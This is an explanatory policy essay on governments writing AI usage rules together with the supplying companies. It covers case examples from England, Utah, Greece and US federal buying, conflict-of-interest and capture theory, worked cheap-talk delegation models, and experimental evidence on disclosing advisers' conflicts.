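# Governments that write AI usage rules together with the company supplying the AI

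## What it means for a government to write rules with the supplier

When a school system, a health department or an army starts to use an AI product, somebody has to decide who may use it, for which tasks, and how closely a person must check its output. These decisions are usage rules, whether they appear in guidance, standards, a protocol or a contract. Public bodies often lack the technical knowledge to write them, and several have asked for help from the supplier, the company that makes or sells the product. The supplier may comment on a draft, write part of it, negotiate over it, or provide text that becomes the rule.

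Suppose an official in a state health department must decide how many of an AI tool's prescriptions a doctor has to review before they reach a pharmacy, as officials in Utah have had to do. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake once in fifty prescriptions, a doctor should review every one, but if it makes one in a hundred thousand, reviewing them all may cancel out most of what the tool saves. The right rule depends on the error rate, which only the supplier has measured. The official can ask for the test results, but the supplier chose the test cases. She can also ask how much review the supplier recommends, but if she adopts its answer unchanged, she is letting the supplier set the rule.

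### Rules on the product and rules on its use

Product rules set what an AI product must be able to do, while usage rules set what staff, pupils or patients may do with it. England has both for classroom AI. In *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, the Department for Education tells developers and suppliers that a product for pupils should filter harmful content, log prompts and responses, and hold back full solutions until the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Separate guidance and training cover teachers' conduct, such as the department's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), which explains what staff must do to use generative AI safely.

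Rules about the product and rules about its use overlap. A chatbot designed to withhold the answer until the pupil has tried already limits how pupils can use it, without any teacher writing a rule. A supplier that helps write the product rules therefore has some influence over the rules on use.

The distinction still helps in judging what a supplier can contribute. Its engineers probably know better than any official whether a filter keeps working through a long conversation. But they have no special knowledge of whether nine-year-olds should do homework with a chatbot, and their employer gains if the answer is yes.

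### Five forms of supplier involvement

Suppliers take part in rule-writing in at least five ways, running roughly from the weakest influence to the strongest.

1. Comment in an open consultation. The government publishes its own draft and anyone may answer. In June 2026 the US General Services Administration, or GSA, which buys for federal agencies, asked for public comment on a draft contract clause about protecting data in large language models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, sent its answer in August.
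2. Invited drafting help. The government picks companies and asks them to work on the text. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Amazon Web Services helped develop the first version of the English classroom standards, according to The Independent's *Phillipson to set out plans to use technology to ‘modernise’ education system*.
3. Negotiated contract terms. Each side can refuse a term, and both sign. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, describes a 30-page privacy and safety standard that Microsoft and two teachers' unions announced in September 2026, legally enforceable once it is in a school district's Microsoft contract. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies belong here too.
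4. The supplier's own document made part of the rule. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a health-care company that wants relief from state rules writes a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. The final version, minus confidential material, becomes Schedule B of the signed agreement.
5. The supplier's acceptable use policy, applied because the government wrote nothing. An acceptable use policy is the supplier's own published list of limits on what customers may do with its product. A school that buys a chatbot and sets no rules has this policy as its rulebook. Federal buyers face the same default: Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes an earlier GSA draft that would have overridden sellers' commercial terms on AI, which implies that those terms otherwise apply.

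Co-writing is any arrangement in which the supplier shapes the wording of usage rules for its own product beyond answering an open consultation. The supplier's acceptable use policy counts even though the government writes none of it, because the policy governs what public employees may do and the government could have replaced it but did not.

The definition excludes comments because of how they work, even though a comment may well have more effect than an afternoon of invited drafting. GSA's draft of March 2026 gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June redraft pulled back from this. It also capped one kind of contractor liability and exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out. Comments can also achieve very little. *Cultural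 Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how a US bank regulator received more than 2,700 letters in 2003 on two rules that would free national banks from more state laws. Excluding form letters, most of the letters opposed the rules, but the regulator kept the core of its proposal.

In both cases, though, the agency controlled the drafting, and people with no commercial interest could object on the same terms as the industry, which they cannot do in a private drafting session. The forms of co-writing also overlap. Utah negotiates the main body of its agreement and also attaches the company's proposal. The English department drew on a ministerial roundtable with technology companies, a literature review and expert interviews, and later on discussions involving more than 1,000 pupils, according to a timeline in *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

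### Why governments do it

The best reason for a government to write rules with the supplier is the supplier's knowledge of its product. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, treats some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and information about systems they could not otherwise examine. An official who refuses all contact with the supplier may write a rule that the product cannot meet, or one that guards against a failure the product never has.

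Writing rules with the supplier can also be faster than passing a law. The main US law on children's online data predates generative AI by more than two decades, and a broader bill passed the Senate in 2024 but stalled after its reintroduction. Microsoft promised that the protections it announced on 9 September 2026 would take effect on 1 November in every district it works with. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told reporters that the unions had acted because "no one else, including the federal government, has stepped up", as Gioino reports. The unions also bargained in a way that few districts could have managed alone.

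Co-writing also saves public money, at least at first. In Utah the company drafts the long proposal, lists the cases it used to test its product for failures, and compiles monthly data on performance and adverse events. The state office and its outside reviewers read and question this material, which presumably costs much less than producing it.

The supplier is usually willing. In September 2025 the Greek government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, which was to lead a pilot in schools. Such a memorandum states an intention to cooperate and usually has no legal force. OpenAI agreed to help design teacher training, give technical support and share best practices for safe classroom use (OpenAI, 2025). A ministry with no experience of chatbots in schools would have had some trouble finding that help elsewhere. The word "memorandum" does not reliably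 indicate legal force, however. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a memorandum of *agreement* and states that all its requirements are mandatory.

### Why it causes worry

The supplier has money at stake in how the rules are worded. Teachmate (2026), a British company that sells an AI platform to teachers, announced in January that its chief executive and technology chief had worked with the Department for Education on developing and refining the English standards. The same post explained how the company's product meets each standard. Nothing in this is improper, and it makes sense to consult people who build classroom tools. But a requirement that a company's product already meets costs that company nothing and may cost its rivals a lot, and officials cannot easily tell which requirements are like this.

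Omitted questions are a harder problem to detect. A supplier can be scrupulous about how schools should use its product and still have little reason to raise whether they should use it at all. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts how industry exerts influence, agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more than any other channel. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly complains that too many US state leaders turn to how to implement AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate.

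Weingarten had called in May 2026 for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. The schools standard that was later agreed with Microsoft bars companion chatbots for students and the use of student data to train models, but it does not ban AI in classrooms. That may be reasonable, since a data contract is an odd place for such a ban, and New York City had imposed a one-year moratorium by other means the week before. Still, the omission suggests that questions about whether to allow AI in classrooms at all are likely to need a forum that doesn't include the supplier.

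Rules written around one product tend to tie the public body to that product. Schedule B of a Utah agreement describes one company's system and the safeguards that company proposed. The Greek pilot uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for academic institutions, with training that OpenAI helps design. Switching to another product later would require new training and perhaps new rules, which could give the supplier more bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

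### Conflict of interest and capture

Critics of co-writing tend to use "conflict of interest" and "capture" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Decision-makers who should serve the public have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from a particular answer. Public rules are captured when they are steered towards the interest of the industry they govern, whether or not anyone intends it.

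The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, separates a primary interest, such as patients' welfare, from a secondary one, such as money or professional advancement. A conflict is a set of circumstances in which the secondary interest might carry undue weight, even if it never influences anyone. People with conflicts often ask to be judged on their decisions rather than their circumstances. The committee replies that the people affected often cannot judge the decision, and those who can may be able to only after the damage is done. The health official without test data has the same problem.

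The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) defines conflict of interest more narrowly, covering only the private interests of public officials. Under that definition, a supplier's engineer who drafts a rule has no conflict because the engineer has no public duty. This seems too narrow for co-writing, where the government gives part of a public job to a company with a private stake in it.

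The standard of proof is higher for capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused it. They accept that requiring intent will miss some cases, because they think people allege capture far too readily. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule that is still worth having. If the supplier's influence made a co-written rulebook more lenient than it should be, but still better than no rulebook, that would be weak capture.

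A conflict of interest does not necessarily bias the result. The academy behind the schools standard counts Microsoft among its partners, so it had a relationship to protect while it bargained. The standard still gives districts the right to cancel and seek damages, requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, and subjects Microsoft to audits. A body without that tie might have won more, but the tie alone doesn't show whether it would have.

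Capture can also occur without a conflict of interest. Kwak describes financial regulators who may have had nothing personal to gain and believed they were serving the public, yet came to see problems much as the banks did, through shared identity, status and social networks. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the firms they regulate and push other viewpoints aside. An official who spends six months learning a product from the people who sell it is an obvious candidate for this kind of capture, even if she has no financial interests to disclose.

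Experts disagree about how far capture has gone in AI policy. Most of those Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they report 249 instances of 27 capture patterns in 100 articles about AI policy. Their count is good evidence that the tactics are common. To show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, they would also need to identify the public interest and show that a policy moved away from it.

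### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Labels such as "partnership" and "standard" reveal little about where an arrangement stands. Four questions do better, and published documents can often answer them.

It matters who writes the first draft, because later readers mostly react to what is on the page, and anything left out of it is likely to stay out. In Utah, the company writes the proposal.

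A government body has much more control over the rules if it can rewrite a clause than if it can only sign or walk away. Utah's office can ask for revisions after it and outside clinical and technical experts have done their reviews, but it does not require a favourable answer to every question on its checklist.

The strongest check on compliance is an independent evaluator, a person or body that tests the product or checks the data and that the supplier neither pays nor chooses. In Utah, officials can test the product themselves before signing, but the company supplies the monthly figures afterwards.

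A contract may let the public body cancel, as the schools standard does. But that right is harder to use once teachers have trained on one product and the school has no replacement ready.

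## What theory predicts when the supplier knows more than the government

A health official deciding how many of an AI tool's prescriptions a doctor must review can set the level from what she already knows, ask the supplier and then decide, or let the supplier write the rule. Economists have studied this choice for more than forty years, usually using the example of a manager and a better-informed employee. Their standard models often favour letting the better-informed party write the rule. However, the models rely on assumptions that governments and AI suppliers only partly meet, and theories of regulatory capture give further reasons to be wary of this approach.

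### Advice from an interested expert

The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows something the decision-maker does not and sends her a message. She then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message affects the two parties only through her action and she cannot check whether it is true. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. The advice can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

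As a numerical example, let x be the amount of review the tool needs, from 0 for the lightest review any such tool could need (which is still some review) to 1 for the heaviest. The supplier knows x from its tests, while the official knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the gap between the rule and x, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The supplier wants b less review than the tool needs, because every review reduces what the tool saves. Both sides know b.

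If the official decides alone, her best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. The average squared error from choosing the middle of an evenly spread range of width w is w²/12, so her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose b is 0.1 and the official asks for advice. If she adopts the supplier's number, a supplier whose tool needs 0.6 will report 0.5. If she adds 0.1 to correct for this, the supplier has a reason to report 0.4, and so on. Exact figures therefore become uninformative, but a coarser statement can still be informative. Suppose the supplier says only whether x is below or above some boundary c. The official then chooses the midpoint of the interval she is told, which is c/2 if x is below c and (1 + c)/2 if it is above.

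The boundary has to sit where the supplier has no reason to lie. A supplier whose tool needs exactly c wants a rule of c − 0.1, and it is indifferent between the two statements only if that figure lies halfway between the official's two responses:

c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

This gives c = 0.7. The official sets a rule of 0.85 after hearing "above 0.7" and 0.35 after hearing "below 0.7". A supplier with x = 0.8 wants 0.7, so it prefers the rule of 0.85. A supplier with x = 0.6 wants 0.5, so it prefers the rule of 0.35. Both statements are therefore credible. The official's average loss is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.031.

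The supplier can't credibly offer a third category. Repeating the calculation with more intervals shows that each must be narrower than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. Because the split is uneven, the official also learns much more from an admission that the tool needs heavy review than from a reassurance. The figure of 0.031 is the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the official ignores the supplier and the supplier has no reason to say anything useful.

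### Letting the supplier write the rule

If the supplier writes the rule, it always writes x − 0.1. The rule is slightly too lenient, and the official's loss is 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of what she loses by taking advice. She loses less because the supplier uses everything it knows when it writes the rule, whereas it holds most of its knowledge back when she makes the final decision.

When b = 0.3, however, the same equation puts the boundary at 1.1, which is off the scale, so the supplier would claim that its tool needs little review whatever the truth. Its advice then conveys no information, and the official's expected loss is again 0.083. Letting the supplier write the rules gives a loss of 0.3², or 0.09, which is slightly worse than deciding alone. The two options are equal when b is about 0.29.

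If b stays at 0.3 but the official knows less, so that x could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the loss from deciding alone is 2²/12, or 0.333. Advice helps again because the bias is now small relative to the range. The boundary falls at 1.6, and the loss with advice is 0.8 × 1.6²/12 + 0.2 × 0.4²/12, or 0.173. The loss from a supplier-written rule is still 0.09, which makes it the best of the three options instead of the worst.

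When the official knows less, her own mistakes do more harm, while the supplier's bias does no more harm than before. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal generally does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for co-writing, but it also implies that a supplier that wants to write the rule has a reason to leave the official poorly informed. She can learn more by doing some testing of her own. If that narrows the range from 1 to 0.5, her loss from deciding alone is only 0.021, far less than the 0.09 from letting a supplier with b = 0.3 write the rule. With a supplier at b = 0.1, she would have to narrow the range to about 0.35 before deciding alone was as good.

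She can also let the supplier write within limits. Suppose b is 0.3 and she sets a floor of 0.3. When x is above 0.6, the supplier writes x − 0.3 and she loses 0.09. When x is lower, the supplier would like to go below the floor but cannot, so it writes 0.3 and her average loss is 0.03. Her overall average loss is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03, or 0.054, which is lower than under any other option at that level of bias. In this example, the best floor equals b.

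| Official's average loss | Decides alone | Takes advice | Supplier writes freely | Supplier writes above a floor of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1, b = 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| x from 0 to 1, b = 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| x from 0 to 2, b = 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

The floor barely matters when the supplier's bias is small. When the bias is large, it decides whether co-writing is worth doing at all.

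### Where the assumptions are weak

In the model, letting the supplier write the rule works only if the official then leaves the text alone. Once she reads a rule of 0.5 from a supplier with b = 0.1, she can work out that the right level is 0.6 and will want to change the rule. A supplier that expects this will write a different rule, and its draft becomes advice again. Public bodies seldom can, or should, promise never to revise a rule, so most real co-writing probably falls between the "advice" and "writes freely" columns.

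In a common compromise, the supplier drafts the rules and the government keeps a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal, here the government, worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) argues in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that this finding fails in a reasonable model of delegation and veto. Whether a veto helps is therefore unsettled in theory, and a government has reasons to keep one that neither model includes, such as having to answer to voters for the rules.

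The official may not know b, or even which values of x are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about which values are likely and has the decision-maker judge each arrangement by its worst case. If she has to choose a fixed set of permitted options, she should give the expert full discretion when b is at most half the range, and none above that. With b = 0.3, the worst loss from a supplier-written rule is 0.09, against 0.25 from fixing the rule at the midpoint. A cautious official who can't say what is likely would therefore let the supplier write the rule in a case where an official working with averages would not.

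He and colleagues also find a better rule, which partly relies on chance. Adapted to a supplier that wants less review, the rule has a strict default that is always available. It never allows options slightly more lenient than the default, but it does allow a range of much more lenient ones, whose limits the official draws at random. This gap stops the supplier from shaving a little off the default every time, because it must either accept the default or make a large move, which suits it only when the tool needs much less review. For b = 0.3, the rule lowers the worst loss only from 0.09 to about 0.081. But it remains the best rule when the official knows only an upper limit on the supplier's bias, which is more realistic. A health department is unlikely to set review levels by lottery, but it could easily write a rule with a strict default and no slightly more lenient options.

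The models also assume that the supplier already knows x, but in practice it decides what to test. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. If the expert will make the decision, he learns what is best for himself. If he has to persuade someone else, who will discount self-serving evidence, he may gather information that is equally useful to both. The other person then does better by asking for advice than by handing over the decision. A supplier that expects to write the review rule may have little reason to measure the errors that would justify a stricter rule.

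Real rules also cover more than one question, which helps the official. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always says yes when asked whether a good is worth buying. But it can truthfully say which of the two is better, because it gains equally from either sale, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An official might similarly learn little by asking whether a tool is safe, and more by asking which of two drugs it handles worse. This works less well if the supplier earns more from one drug than the other, and Wolitzky doubts that such honesty survives small changes in what the seller wants.

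The problem changes most when the official can inspect the supplier's evidence. Cheap talk models cover claims that nobody can check, and Wolitzky treats verifiable evidence in a different kind of model. If suppliers can show test records that they cannot fake, the one with the best results will show them. The official will then assume that a silent supplier has worse results, so the next best will show its records too, until only the supplier with the worst results has nothing to gain by showing them. For this to work, the official has to know that the records exist and be suspicious when a supplier doesn't show them. Telling her about a conflict of interest helps much less than showing her the evidence, since people in experiments have often corrected too little for an adviser's disclosed bias.

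People in laboratory experiments also don't behave quite as the models predict. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) had managers choose among three projects when only a worker knew the circumstances. In three of the four possible situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120, 80 or 10 points from the three projects, while the worker earned 10, 80 or 120. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then decide, or let the worker choose from a list of permitted projects.

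Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed. Managers who delegated shortened the list as a clash became more likely, much as theory predicts. But how often managers delegated rather than asked for advice showed no significant trend as a clash became more likely, and they often kept the decision. They had some reason to keep it, because the workers' messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a few trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for workers whose interests mostly agree with the managers'. An official who asks for advice before she delegates may therefore do better than the table suggests, at least where the supplier would also lose from a bad rule.

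### Bringing in a second expert

If an unbiased expert knew x, the official could ignore the supplier. Real evaluators make mistakes, but if the official adopts an evaluator's unbiased estimate, her average loss is only the estimate's average squared error. She therefore does better with the evaluator than with a supplier-written rule whenever the evaluator's typical error is smaller than the supplier's bias, b. When b is large, even a fairly rough independent test is better than letting the supplier write the rule.

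Experts with a stake in a decision can help the person making it, depending on the direction of their biases. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider two biased experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other in front of the decision-maker. If both are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing, and listening to both can do harm. In one example, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the decision-maker's loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the less biased expert, but at least 0.0247 if both experts' messages influence her, because the more biased expert distorts the other's report.

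A rival supplier usually falls into this category if the rule will also govern its product, because both companies want less review. It favors more review only if it gains from stricter treatment of its competitor, and then it would be of little use without access to the competitor's test results.

Experts who lean in opposite directions do far better. Suppose a patient-safety group wants more review than is right and a supplier with b = 0.3 wants less. The group first recommends a level of review. The supplier may then object, but the official accepts the objection only if the supplier proposes a level at least 0.6 lower. If the group has told the truth, its recommendation is 0.3 above the level the supplier wants, and a successful objection would leave the rule at least 0.3 below that level, so the supplier gains nothing by objecting. If the group has exaggerated, the supplier gains by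 objecting, and the group ends up with a rule that is too lenient. The group therefore tells the truth.

The method works whenever x is above 0.6. Otherwise, the scale has no room for the supplier's objection, and the official learns only that x is 0.6 or less. Her average loss is 0.018, although the same supplier's advice was worthless on its own. This result holds however strongly the group favours review.

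Krishna and Morgan show, however, that two experts together reveal nothing if each one's bias is at least half the range. The order in which the experts speak also matters. In one example, a moderate and an extremist are useful only when the moderate speaks second. Asking both at once can in principle reveal everything, but this fails if their information contains even slight errors. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals may bring out the whole truth when the experts lean in opposite directions.

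### When the official's own judgement shifts

So far we have assumed that the official wants what is best for the public and that only the supplier is biased. Theories of capture allow for her decisions to be biased too. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. Governments can help firms by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get this help, while the many people who each lose a little have hardly any reason to find out. Stigler's evidence included US states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railways.

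Stigler's theory makes b harder to estimate. A supplier may want light rules on how much people use its product and heavy rules on what a competing product must do before it can be used. An official who adjusts the supplier's advice only for a bias toward leniency will miss the request for heavy rules, and may even take it as a sign of good faith. People disagree about how common such requests are in technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It adds that schools, health-care businesses, lawyers and media companies, whose interests AI threatens, could also try to sway a regulator.

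*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance then turn for help to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. In Dessein's model, a supplier-written rule is attractive when the official knows very little, which is also a condition that makes capture likely. The two claims are compatible because Dessein compares the options for one decision and holds the official's knowledge fixed. If she relies on the supplier year after year and never builds expertise of her own, she may make the best choice each time and still end up in a poor position.

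A supplier can influence a government without persuading anyone. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), described lobbying as help with a legislator's own work. Lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, so those legislators can do more on the issue than their time would otherwise allow. The theory was about legislatures, but it fits co-writing well. When a supplier drafts a protocol for an official who already wants to use AI, the protocol gets finished while projects that no company offers to help with wait. Checking the draft for bias would not reveal this effect, because every sentence could be accurate and the supplier would still have changed what the government spends its time on.

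Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) examines what happens when companies disclose too much. The models assume that reading a message takes no effort, but Wagner argued that in US rulemaking, agencies have to consider whatever people submit, and the law doesn't require participants to be brief. Well-funded companies can send so much technical material that officials struggle to manage it and public-interest groups drop out because they cannot afford to keep up, a problem Wagner called information capture. A supplier that hands over every log and test result may therefore leave the official no better informed than if it had handed over nothing, unless someone on her side has time to read them.

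### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

These theories describe different channels of influence, and the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues give some idea of which ones people in AI policy had noticed. They asked experts what outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts raised agenda-setting most often, followed by advocacy (13 interviews), academic capture (10) and information management (9). Media capture and cultural capture through status each came up in 7.

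Agenda-setting fits Hall and Deardorff's account better than the advice models, which leave it out because both sides in them already agree on the question. Wagner's concern resembles information management, which about half of the experts raised. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Stigler's barriers to competition were less prominent among their main concerns.

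The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Only seventeen people were interviewed, more than two years before Microsoft and the teachers' unions announced their schools standard. The interviews were also about national policy, where companies have to compete for officials' attention, whereas a supplier already has that attention in a drafting session the government has arranged.

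Later research has used documents instead of interviews. Birhane and colleagues searched press coverage for patterns of capture, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how evidence reaches regulators through public comments. Both approaches can cover far more cases than 17 interviews, but they are less suited to studying private drafting, which leaves few public records.

### A seat for a third party

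Wei and colleagues recommended giving civil society more access to policymaking, among other changes. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had developed this idea more fully in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), calling it tripartism. They thought cooperation between regulators and companies was often worth having, since it is cheaper than constant enforcement and can produce better rules. But the close relationship that allows cooperation also makes capture possible. They proposed keeping the relationship and adding a public-interest group with three rights: access to all the information the regulator has, participation in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

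The group can also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted its seat to be contestable, allowing a rival group to replace a captured one. A group might also refuse every compromise and block rules that would benefit the public, and negotiations with three parties take longer. Suppliers will object to sharing test data with an organisation that may publish it or campaign against them.

Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that giving a safety group the right to information matters more than giving it a seat in the talks. The 0.018 result depends on the group knowing x as well as the supplier does. Without the data, the group can only ask for more review whatever the truth, so its request is predictable and the official learns nothing from it. The group does not have to be impartial. A teachers' union may oppose a classroom chatbot partly to protect jobs, and a medical association may want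 doctors to review every prescription partly because doctors charge for it. Either could still keep a supplier honest if it had the test results, because its interests are opposed to the supplier's.

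## Experiments and outcomes in medicine and aviation

Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers helped write the rules for their own products long before AI companies did. In the United States, a drug's maker proposes the label's wording and a regulator approves it, while an aircraft's maker drafts its flight manual. Medical societies publish guidelines on which drugs doctors should prescribe, and many guideline writers have financial ties to the companies that make those drugs.

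In medicine, researchers have compared what guidelines recommend with who had paid their authors. In aviation, investigators have traced plane crashes back to decisions about training. Nobody has comparable figures for AI usage rules. The evidence from medicine and aviation can show how people behave when an adviser has a stake in the answer, but not how often co-written AI rules go wrong.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

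The usual response to a conflict of interest is to require the person who has it to disclose it. In Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, the official knows exactly how biased the supplier is and corrects for it perfectly. In practice, people have to guess how much to correct, and disclosing the conflict may change how the adviser behaves.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking students to guess the value of six jars of coins, each holding between $10 and $30. For each jar, the students first read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely and knew the range of values. They then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. A guess within 50 cents of the true value earned $5, and a guess more than $5 off earned nothing.

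Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted accurate guesses too. The others earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. For about half of these conflicted advisers, the guesser saw a note in bold type explaining how the adviser was paid. The rest of the guessers did not know this.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48. Conflicted advisers suggested $20.16 when the conflict was hidden and $24.16 when the guesser knew about it. Advisers also recorded private estimates and received a bonus if these were accurate. Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10.

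Cain discusses a problem that complicates this result in a doctoral thesis also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People tended to underestimate the value of the jars' contents, so inflated advice sometimes pushed their guesses closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right, but individual guesses were widely scattered and the typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

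The second experiment, published six years later in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), used a task that people understood better. Its 261 participants advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, but only advisers saw its tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser and estimator stayed paired for four rounds and learned some of the true prices along the way. Advisers who had to disclose copied out by hand a sentence explaining how they were paid.

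| Conflicted advisers only | Coins, conflict hidden | Coins, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice above the adviser's own estimate | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Gap between the advice and the guess | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Guessers in the house study discounted the advice more when they knew about the advisers' conflict of interest, but not by enough to offset the increase in the advisers' overestimates. When the conflict was hidden, the advice was about $46,000 above the true price and guessers took off about $11,000, or a quarter of the excess. When they knew about the conflict, the advice was about $64,000 too high and they took off about $26,000, or 40%.

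Their average guess was about $39,000 too high instead of $31,000. That difference could be due to chance, as could the extra discounting in the coin study. But guessers' earnings on the houses fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop.

Cain and his co-authors had two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers might exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. Follow-up studies gave mixed support to the first idea, since a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure because they feared losing all credibility. The evidence for the second was stronger, as people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

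People also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Students were warned that the suggestion was random, that whoever made it wanted a high answer, that whoever made it wanted a low one, or that whoever made it might have had a motive. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. An official who reads in a supplier's draft that doctors should review one prescription in twenty may have the same trouble ignoring that figure, even if she knows who wrote it.

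### When disclosure helps

Other experimenters have found conditions under which disclosure works, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two of them. Work by Church and Kuang suggests that disclosure helps more when listeners can punish biased advisers, and work by Koch and Schmidt suggests that listeners can learn how much to discount advice after many rounds of feedback. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah doubt that either condition is common outside the laboratory, where bias is hard to spot and people get few chances to learn.

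Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has come to believe in a sponsor's drug isn't lying, so a patient looking for signs of dishonesty will find none. The same is true of a supplier's engineer who sincerely thinks the product needs little supervision.

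Competition may matter more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A government could benefit from this competitive pressure while it is choosing a supplier, but most of the pressure is gone once it has signed with one and begun to draft the rules.

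It is unclear whether officials would do better than students. Cain lists managers in government agencies, along with institutional investors and attorneys, among the experienced people who might know how much to discount. An official who has bought software for twenty years may well know how salespeople exaggerate. But if she is writing her first rules for an AI product and won't learn for a year or more whether they were too lenient, she is more like a house buyer. The supplier may have already negotiated the same rules with ten other governments.

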